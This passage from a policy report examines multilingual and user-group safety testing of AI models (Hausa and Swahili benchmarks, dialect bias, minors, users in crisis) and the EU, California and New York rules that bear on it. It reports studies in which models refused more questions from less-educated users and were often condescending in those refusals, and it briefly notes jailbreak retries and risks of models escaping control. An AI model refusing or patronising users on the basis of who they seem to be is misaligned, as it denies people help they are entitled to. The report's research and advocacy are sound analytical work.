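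The benchmarks' descriptions often did not match the published data. TukaBench's paper describes 986 items in Hausa, but the published version has 300. Another project's web page lists 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that doesn't exist. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 items is presented as a new resource, but it merges three earlier collections. Four Swahili datasets share some tweets but label them differently, so good results on several of these datasets are not independent evidence.

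The clearest comparison between languages comes from UbuntuGuard, which put Hausa and Swahili material through the same translation process and set a minimum translation-quality score of 70. The translated conversations passed easily in both languages, and the Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa policy documents scored only 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released them anyway.

Whole subjects can also be missing. The table lists the best available source for each kind of harm. "Native" means people wrote the material in that language.

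| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted from English | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native, partial | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted from English | Native |
| Misinformation | AI-written or translated | Native | Translated |

The gaps for self-harm and sexual content may be especially serious because people often discuss these subjects indirectly, in expressions that a translation from English would not contain. The amount of digital text in a language doesn't explain every gap. Swahili has native material on misinformation because researchers collected Swahili tweets around an election, while French has none.

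Multi-turn conversations are another weak point. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models still gave harmful answers in such conversations 42% to 71% of the time in low-resource languages. The only multi-turn safety data they found for Hausa and Swahili came from a single project that used AI to write the dialogues.

Even careful local work doesn't guarantee reliable labels. One project recruited Kenyan fact-checkers to sort extreme speech by severity, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13). Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, which the project had designed for comparing countries. Only six of the 25 subsets included a figure for agreement among human labellers in that language.

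The audit covers three languages, and one person assessed each subset, so it can't show how often coverage claims fail in general. It does show that the number of languages a benchmark claims to cover is poor evidence of how well it tests any one of them. A regulator would need to know how many items the test contains for each language, who wrote them and who checked them.

### What developers disclose

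Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 open-weight and 8 closed. They gave each release one point for each of five disclosures: the languages in the training data, any multilingual test, the languages tested, a method for detecting contamination, and its results. The average score was 1.87 out of 5. Open-weight models averaged 2.47 and closed models 0.75.

Eight of the 23 releases reported no multilingual dataset, and only three reported any check for contamination. The three most popular multilingual datasets each appeared in only four releases, so buyers could rarely compare two models on the same one.

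Only four releases reported multilingual safety tests: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A. The auditors found no such tests for Google's Gemma or OpenAI's GPT models, which were also in the sample.

Anthropic's later system cards continue the practice. In the April 2026 card's test of harmful requests in seven languages, no language differs from English by more than 0.53 percentage points. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives only a combined figure for that test and warns that "output quality varies by language". The model averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, and the card also reports results on a second such test, MILU. Anthropic has since released a newer version (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

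Using MILU is an improvement, because its makers wrote it for Indian languages instead of translating an English test. Uppadhyay and colleagues had found that developers almost never used such datasets. According to a reader's summary on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports 93.2% on the translated Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE, a knowledge test in 44 languages. The similar scores on Global MMLU and MILU are encouraging, but the tests differ in difficulty and languages, so the scores don't show whether the model answers questions about India as accurately as questions about the United States.

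To evaluate its models, OpenAI hired professionals to translate MMLU into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and described the translated test in the system card for o1. For GPT-5, it reported results in 13 languages. Professional translation should prevent many machine translation errors, but the test still includes questions about American law and morals.

### Many languages or better tests

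Developers favour translated tests partly because they are cheap. Al Sahili and colleagues estimated that translating their whole collection into 11 languages would cost about $97 with the AI model they chose. Translation also makes results easier to compare across languages. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in English and 70% of the same questions in Swahili, the gap can't be due to differences in subject matter, though it might be due to bad translation.

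Local datasets can test things that a translated benchmark never would. PolitiKweli, the Swahili election dataset, contains 6,345 tweets that mix Swahili and English and 211 in Swahili alone, with labels that separate true claims from false ones. A model that does well on formal, translated Swahili might struggle with this mixture, which is how many people in the region actually write. However, PolitiKweli covers only one subject, has very little pure Swahili, and will become less relevant as the election recedes. A developer also couldn't use it to compare a model's performance in Swahili and French, as a translated benchmark allows, because it has no French equivalent.

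Testers can also improve quality by asking fewer questions. The full Global MMLU has about 14,000 questions per language, but 16 of its 42 languages have only machine translations. In a smaller version called Lite, which has 400 questions per language, people translated or corrected every question. Lite now covers 23 languages, according to Cohere's *Global MMLU* page. For a model that scores 90%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points on 400 questions and 0.5 on 14,000, so Lite can detect a large gap between languages but not a small one. It is still the better choice for most purposes, because extra questions reduce random error but don't fix bad translations.

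Uppadhyay and colleagues argue that the field should accept some variation between languages in order to get meaningful tests. A developer could use a carefully checked translated test to compare languages, and add a smaller local test wherever many people rely on the model. The local test would cost more per question, but only it could show whether a model understands the questions its Swahili-speaking users actually ask.

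## Testing for users who differ by age, health, dialect or education

A prompt in Swahili shows which language the answer has to work in, but a prompt rarely reveals that its author is 15, left school early or is thinking about suicide. Testers can study such users in four ways: changing one trait in otherwise identical prompts, having another AI model play the user, recruiting real people, or analysing records of real conversations. These methods can give different results. In a study with real people, an AI shopping assistant completed 51% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American English. Tests with simulated users alone would have shown no sign of this gap.

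### When nobody knows who is asking

The same answer can be safe for one user and dangerous for another. Advice to fast for a day is harmless for most adults but risky for someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this problem by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and personal finance. Healthcare and finance professionals invented clients with different levels of vulnerability, based on problems such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7 for a generic user and for particular clients. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients.

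To test whether users could help by describing themselves, the researchers also added up to five facts about the client to each question. They tried the facts users said they would be most likely to mention and the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set fully closed the gap. The exact scores are uncertain because no experts checked the judge's ratings, and reading about a client's debts may make the judge more likely to find risks. But a developer who grades every answer for an average user will miss some of this harm.

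### Changing one trait at a time

The least expensive way to test for these differences is to copy a prompt, change one detail about the person and compare the answers. Mahmud Omar and colleagues did this with 1,000 emergency-department cases in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. They tested each case with 32 different social and demographic labels, such as Black, homeless or high-income, and left the clinical facts unchanged. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

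According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, AI models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) then tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o.

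In an earlier experiment, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024) varied the user instead of the patient. They put a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, all three models tested gave fewer correct answers to users with little education or weak English. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users with both traits, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.74% of the time.

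Those models are now old, and the researchers admit that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. Real users also rarely describe where they live and their schooling before asking a biology question.

A more general weakness is that the result depends on how the tester signals the trait. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of a user's race: a first name, a dialect, earlier chats and an explicit label. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. For each prompt, they measured how much the answer differed from the one the model gave without the signal.

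The way the researchers signalled race mattered more than the race itself. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical when race was signalled in the same way, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation was only about 0.66 when the same race was signalled in different ways. GPT-5.2's legal advice seemed to favour Black users with some signals and disadvantage them with others, so a developer who used only one signal could have reported a bias in either direction.

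Dialect is a particularly important signal because people reveal it without meaning to. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements in African American English and matching ones in Standard American English. According to *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), the models linked the African American versions with less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments. The models were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt named the group openly, so a test that used only explicit labels would have missed the prejudice.

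Later studies suggest that the problem is wider than the first tests showed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) found a stronger bias when a model compared two texts directly, as it might when ranking job applicants. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found that bias in housing judgments extended to Nigerian varieties of English.

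Models can also refuse some users less often. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two small open-weight models. The models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but less often when the prompt imitated African American or Singaporean English. The answers to the dialect prompts were also less sanitised. The researchers wrote these prompts with AI help instead of collecting them from native speakers, so the results show how models react to a few strong markers of dialect, not to ordinary speech.

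In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how fluency affects the answers AI models give to people who learned English as a second language. They had an AI model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of skill. The 34 open-weight models they tested mostly corrected spelling and grammar, but gave weaker answers to requests with poor vocabulary or organisation. Raising one of these qualities by a point on a four-point scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, so going from the worst level to the best would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. Each effect is modest, but a user with weak English may have several of these problems at once.

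### Simulated users

Changing a prompt works less well for testing AI agents, because their tasks involve a long exchange. Developers often have a second model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, the simulated customer might ask to return an order, and the agent must follow the shop's rules and change the right records.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o, an older model. The researchers chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from ones the agent never completed with simulated customers to ones it always did, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with American participants.

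| Age | Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% |

The simulation's average was almost exactly right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The figure for the oldest speakers of African American English is the least certain because it comes from only 22 people. Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates of 43.5% to 46.2%, which did not differ significantly from those of young Americans.

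An average can be correct even when individual results are wrong, because errors can cancel out. On tasks of equal difficulty, the simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Some of each gap is due to chance, since the researchers ran each task only five times with a simulated customer. But chance in those runs affects both groups' figures, so it can't easily explain why the gap is so much larger for speakers of African American English.

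One reason for the mismatch is that simulated customers are too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same benchmark. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to real users, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

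A developer could tell the simulator to act like an older person or one with little schooling, but that adds more guesswork. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well models imitate survey respondents. How well they did varied with the respondent's education, gender and age, which the overall score did not show.

### Recruiting real people

Real participants get confused and impatient in ways that simulated users do not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models or, as a control, any other source they liked. The models do very well on medical exams, but people who used them did no better than the control group.

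The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. According to Nature Asia (2026), they concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict such problems. However, the participants were acting out invented cases, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or panic and describe it worse.

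The main drawback of this method is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 11-point gap between dialects, a tester needs about 300 conversations from each group. A 5-point gap would take about 1,600 per group, and more if each person contributes several conversations. Repeating this for every group before every release would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead run a large study occasionally and use it to check whether the cheaper tests are still accurate.

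### A tutoring trial with an uneven benefit

A study with real people can also show who benefits from a model. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and the educational technology organisation Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classrooms to use Gemini's tutoring feature in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks.

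Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms than in the others, though the benefit was uneven. A gain of this size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

| Pupils | Estimated effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | +0.26 |
| Starting maths score one standard deviation below average | +0.06 |
| Starting maths score one standard deviation above average | +0.45 |
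| Grade 7 | −0.08 |
| Grade 8 | +0.35 |

The second and third rows assume that the benefit rises steadily with the starting score, as the researchers' own analysis does. On that assumption, weaker pupils gained almost nothing. Grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than those who had ordinary lessons. Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged in Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, that stronger pupils had benefited most, but did not mention the Grade 7 result.

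The researchers looked for differences by starting maths score, reading score, gender, age and grade. The results for maths score and grade remain statistically significant after the usual correction for making five comparisons. The small loss in Grade 7 is less certain than the difference between the grades, because only 16 Grade 7 classrooms took part.

A school that saw only the average benefit might give the tutor to the pupils who are furthest behind, although they seem to gain the least. The benefit varied with how much maths a pupil already knew, but did not differ significantly between boys and girls or between younger and older pupils within a grade. Breaking the results down by the usual demographic categories would therefore not have revealed the problem.

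### Learning from real conversations

Unlike outsiders, developers have records of what their users actually ask. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's records to test whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. They took the first message of real chats, had six models answer it for users with different names, and compared the answers. An AI model did most of the reading so that few people would see private conversations. Human raters checked its judgments on chats from public datasets.

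The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of answers by gender or race. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared, on average, in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to random English requests, but the rate was above 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the models, for a story.

These results are reassuring about names but not about other differences between users. Each comparison kept the user's message the same, so it could not detect a disadvantage that comes from how people write, such as in dialect or weak English. The AI reader also agreed less with human raters about racial stereotypes than about gender stereotypes. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the chats are private. The developer also decides what to look for and what to publish.

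### Minors and people in crisis

AI systems should often answer children and people in a mental health crisis differently from ordinary adults. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra apply stricter rules for users under 18, but those rules protect a 15-year-old only if the system identifies the user as a minor.

Suppose a system recognises 80% of minors. It gives suitable answers to 98% of sensitive requests from the minors it recognises and 70% of those from minors it mistakes for adults. Overall, minors get suitable answers to 92.4% of their sensitive requests, but a test in which the model is given the user's age would show 98%. A developer should therefore publish how often the system recognises minors and how often it mistakes adults for minors. If the system classified users as minors more readily, it would protect more minors but restrict more adults.

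Models may not be good at judging age from writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to match three answers to authors aged 17, 28 and 45. It reports wrong matches and poorly calibrated confidence. Three answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and a company's own system may use more evidence than one piece of text.

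Even though only a small share of users are in crisis, they number many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the percentages of ChatGPT users who show signs of three problems in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The third column of the table shows how many people these percentages represent among 800 million weekly users, the minimum for that time according to *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025).

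| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of messages also counts less explicit signs, which the share of users excludes.

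In a general test that reflected ordinary use, only about five of every 10,000 messages would show signs of suicidal thoughts. Answering all five badly would lower a model's overall score by only 0.05 percentage points, and even if the model answered all five well, its true failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 45%. A tester would have to draw about 2 million random messages to find 1,000 relevant ones, so a rare group needs its own test, just as drugs need separate studies in children.

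OpenAI built such tests with help from clinicians. An automated grader rated the October version of GPT-5 as behaving as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the August version. Because OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, the test can show whether a new model is better than an old one, but not what share of real users in crisis get bad answers or how many people are at risk.

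The length of test conversations also matters. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes broken down in long conversations, a failure that single-message tests would miss. It later added a test using long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. It also said it would test every new model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI adopted these tests voluntarily and could drop them.

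Estimates of how many users are in crisis are uncertain. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. If 0.15% of users show these signs, the detector will flag about 0.63% of all users, and only about one in five of those flagged will be showing signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases, and that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

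Even experts disagree about what a good answer is. When clinicians graded the same answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time. A regulator who required a score of at least 95% for users in crisis would therefore have to specify how to grade the answers. Otherwise, whether a developer passed might depend on which clinicians it hired.

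### Privacy and the risk of stereotyping

To publish results by race, health or age, a developer has to know these things about some users. It could ask them, which many would resent, or guess from their conversations, which is more intrusive and often wrong. A rule requiring results for every group could give companies a reason to build user profiles they would not otherwise need.

Testers can avoid most of these privacy problems, but they lose information. Recruited volunteers can agree to share their details, and invented users have no privacy to protect. In Sierra Leone, the researchers obtained parents' consent and removed personal details from the chats before analysing them. But pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, so nobody could link a conversation to a pupil's test score. The researchers could see that weaker pupils gained less, but not what had gone wrong in their sessions.

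Another objection is that testing by group could lead models to stereotype. If a developer trains a model to do well on a test of "older users", the model may start to simplify its answers for everyone over 65. Deciding what counts as a stereotype can also be hard. Eloundou and colleagues found that a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might welcome the suggestion, and others would find it insulting.

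The best safeguard is to state before the test whether the trait should change the answer. Tonneau and colleagues used only questions whose correct answers did not depend on race or gender, so they could treat any consistent gap as bias. But giving the standard adult answer to a child or someone who takes insulin might be a mistake.

Developers could also train a model to respond carefully to the labels used in the test without changing how it treats real people. This is a realistic worry because, in the dialect studies, models that described African Americans favorably as a group still gave harsh judgments of their dialect. A regulator could make this harder by requiring tests to signal membership in each group in several ways and keeping some of those signals secret.

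Where possible, it is better to define groups by what appears in the conversation, such as weak English, a stated age or a mention of suicide. The FDA's draft rules for oximeters similarly sort volunteers by skin tone instead of race. A developer can test for these features without building a profile of anyone. But this misses people who reveal nothing about themselves, such as a diabetic who asks for a fasting plan without mentioning insulin. For them, a useful test would check whether the model asks about health conditions before giving the plan.

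## What laws and pledges now ask of frontier developers

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a developer to test its model in a particular language or report results for a particular group of users. The closest thing is a voluntary pledge that a group of developers made in New Delhi in February 2026. The laws in the EU, California and New York are mostly about preventing catastrophes. Rules on results for different groups are stricter for products with a defined use, such as hiring software and medical devices, but the EU has postponed its rules and the FDA's are only guidance.

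### The New Delhi pledge

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on February 19, 2026. Under one of the two commitments, companies will publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that under the other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", they will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The companies will keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

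This is a promise to help build tests. It doesn't require a company to run them on each new model or publish the scores, so a signatory could pay for a Hindi dataset, keep its model's results private and still honour the pledge. The ministry's wording, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, also concerns the "effectiveness" of AI systems, so a developer could meet it with capability tests alone. That fits the tone of the summit. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 15 references to AI safety in the declaration from the first AI summit, in 2023, and none in the New Delhi declaration.

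Accounts differ on who signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus India's BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues count 13. No Chinese developer is among the 11, although Chinese companies make many of the best models that anyone can download.

The pledge leaves most of the practical questions open. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026) shows that Vaishnaw had the text displayed instead of reading it out, and that he gave no list of languages, measure of success or means of oversight. The Asia Group reports that the usage statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but reports no deadline for the evaluations. It expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process,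 which is also voluntary and in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. The OECD announced in March on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) page that a revised version was coming.

Signatories have done relevant work, but some of the most substantial began before the pledge. Microsoft researchers helped create Bhat, Hamna and colleagues' *Samiksha*, an evaluation in 11 languages used in India. The team first asked local organisations what people would want to know about subjects such as health and farming. Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the evaluation includes more than 25,000 queries and 100,000 human judgments. A few days before the pledge, Anthropic announced it was working with two of the *Samiksha* partners on tests of Indian-language tasks in agriculture and law. It also said it had spent six months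 gathering better training data in ten Indian languages.

Since the pledge, Anthropic has reported results on the Indian-language test MILU, but it has stopped publishing a safety rate for each language. It now publishes only a combined rate, which the pledge also permits.

Advocates of multilingual testing still see the pledge as an achievement. Bhatia and colleagues call it the first of its kind and credit years of work by researchers and civil-society groups. They also warn that it could become a "box-checking exercise" and object that developers can choose their own evaluators when they give researchers special access. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that he hoped the commitments would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that child safety and other dangers came up constantly at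 the summit but were missing from its official outcome. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", as quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

The advocates are right that the pledge gives them something to hold companies to. It would be more useful if it included a numerical target that a company could fail to meet. Developers continue to favour this kind of agreement. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten further principles, the Dumfries House Principles, in December 2026.

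### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under Article 53, a developer must document how it trained and tested such a model, including the evaluation results, and give the documentation to regulators on request. It must also describe any methods it used to detect bias in its data. Some open-source models are exempt from this requirement. The article doesn't mention any language or group of users.

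Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's template has a field for the languages in it. A reader in Malta might learn from the summary that a model was trained partly on Maltese text, but the Act gives that reader no right to know whether anyone tested the model in Maltese. These articles do not require tests in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

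Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

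A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta, which joined the New Delhi pledge, refused to sign the code. Signatories to its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
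- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and the code lists discriminatory bias as a model trait that can contribute to these risks. It does not specify any languages or user groups for which developers must report results.

If a model gave dangerous medical advice in Romanian to many people, the Commission could call that a systemic risk to public health and demand tests in Romanian. The developer could reply that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and that poor performance in Romanian is a lack of capability. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, but the Act's mention of fundamental rights gives the Commission a reasonable case.

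Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, rather than rely on developers' tests, and to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would have some experience of multilingual testing to draw on, because EU representatives took part in the ten-language exercise that Vij and colleagues describe.

### California and New York

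California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a short report that includes the languages the model supports. The law doesn't define "supports" or require any evidence, so a developer could list Swahili even if its only test in that language was a set of exam questions. Still, the list is public and compulsory, so legislators could build on it by requiring developers to state which listed languages they had tested for safety.

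The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

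These large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published framework. This could make some voluntary promises to test across different groups enforceable, though a company could avoid that risk by not making them. If a company wrote in its framework that it would test for weapons-related help in ten languages and then tested only in English, California's attorney general could take it to court.

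New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act doesn't require tests in any language or for any group. New York City's hiring law does require results by sex and race, but it applies to employers who use automated tools, not to frontier developers.

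### Why catastrophic risk calls for different tests

Suppose families ask a model about fever medicine for children in 500,000 Swahili conversations a year. The model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 1,000 of these conversations and in 1 in 10,000 similar English ones. About 500 Swahili-speaking families would get dangerous advice, 450 more than at the English rate. If 60 children became seriously ill, they would fall ill in different homes on different days, so their illnesses would not be a single incident. Bad medical advice is also not one of the three kinds of conduct in California's law. The developer could assess every catastrophic risk thoroughly and never find the problem.

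The two aims also require different measurements. A model that refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests in Swahili is probably safe for ordinary users, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A tester worried about attackers therefore searches for the weakest point in any language, while one worried about users needs a representative sample of each group's questions to measure how often they get bad answers.

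A model's weakness in a language can justify less testing for some risks and more for others. If a model can barely use Yoruba, it probably can't explain in Yoruba how to make a weapon, so a developer could reasonably give Yoruba a low priority in weapons tests. But the same weakness is a reason to do more testing of how the model answers Yoruba speakers' medical questions.

Laws about catastrophes can still lead to some multilingual testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, attackers don't all work in English. Such tests would help users only where the same safeguards also protect them.

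### Rules for products with a defined use

The EU Act is much more specific about "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, assesses credit or sorts emergency patients. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be "sufficiently representative" and, where applicable, to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. The data must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. For example, a company that sold an exam-marking system to Polish schools could not rely on essays by American pupils to train and test it.

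The Act also requires a system's technical documentation to give its accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. The instructions for buyers must include its performance for such groups "when appropriate". The Act thus requires inclusion and a form of reporting, but it doesn't set a minimum sample for each group or limit the gap in performance between groups.

These duties have not started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies would follow were not ready. Missing guidance also stalled the FDA's Diversity Action Plans, but the EU duties have fixed dates and will begin without further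 action by a regulator.

When the duties start, they will mostly bind the company that sells the high-risk system. If that company builds its exam marker on a frontier model, it must check the results for Polish pupils. The model's developer must give the company information about the model's abilities and limits, but doesn't have to run that check. The company might find a weakness that only the developer can fix.

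The FDA takes a similar approach to AI in medical devices. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies test a device on data that represent its intended patients and report how well it works in subgroups, such as those based on age, sex, race or severity of disease. Guidance isn't binding, but most companies with a new AI device need the FDA's permission to sell it, and the agency can ask for more data before deciding. A general chatbot usually doesn't go through this review because its developer doesn't offer it as a tool for diagnosis or treatment, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

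Both sets of rules depend on the maker stating what the product is for. A company that sells software for reading chest scans can say which patients will have the scans, so a regulator can check whether the test data match those patients. The developer of a general-purpose model can't say in advance who will use it, but it has records of which languages people use and what they ask about. A regulator could use those records to define the groups.

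### Opposition from the US federal government

The Trump administration opposes AI rules framed around diversity or bias. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. In its AI plan, published the same day, the administration told NIST to remove references to the subject from its guide to managing AI risks. In December 2025 the president signed another order, setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In that order he singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force models to give false answers.

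The administration also resists international rules. At the New Delhi summit, Fortune reports, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI, although the United States endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration.

This makes it very unlikely for now that the federal government will require coverage by race or sex. A requirement by language also looks unlikely, since the president made English the official language of the United States in March 2025. The purchasing order may discourage developers who sell to the government from training models to treat groups differently, even when there is a good reason to.

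But these orders block less than they might seem to. They don't forbid companies from testing their models in Swahili or publishing the results. An executive order can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. The December order told officials to exempt state child-safety laws from their proposal for Congress to override state AI laws, so states may have more freedom to require tests for users under 18 than tests broken down by race. The EU can set conditions for models sold in Europe regardless of U.S. policy.

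How a rule is framed also matters. NIH still requires researchers to include women and minorities because Congress wrote that duty into law, and the FDA replaced its guidance on "diversity" in trials with guidance on "participation" that covers many of the same traits. A rule requiring developers to report how often safeguards fail in each major language could fairly be described as a security or accuracy measure, which would give the administration less to object to.

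### The rules side by side

| Instrument | Binding? | Groups named | Result required | Penalty |
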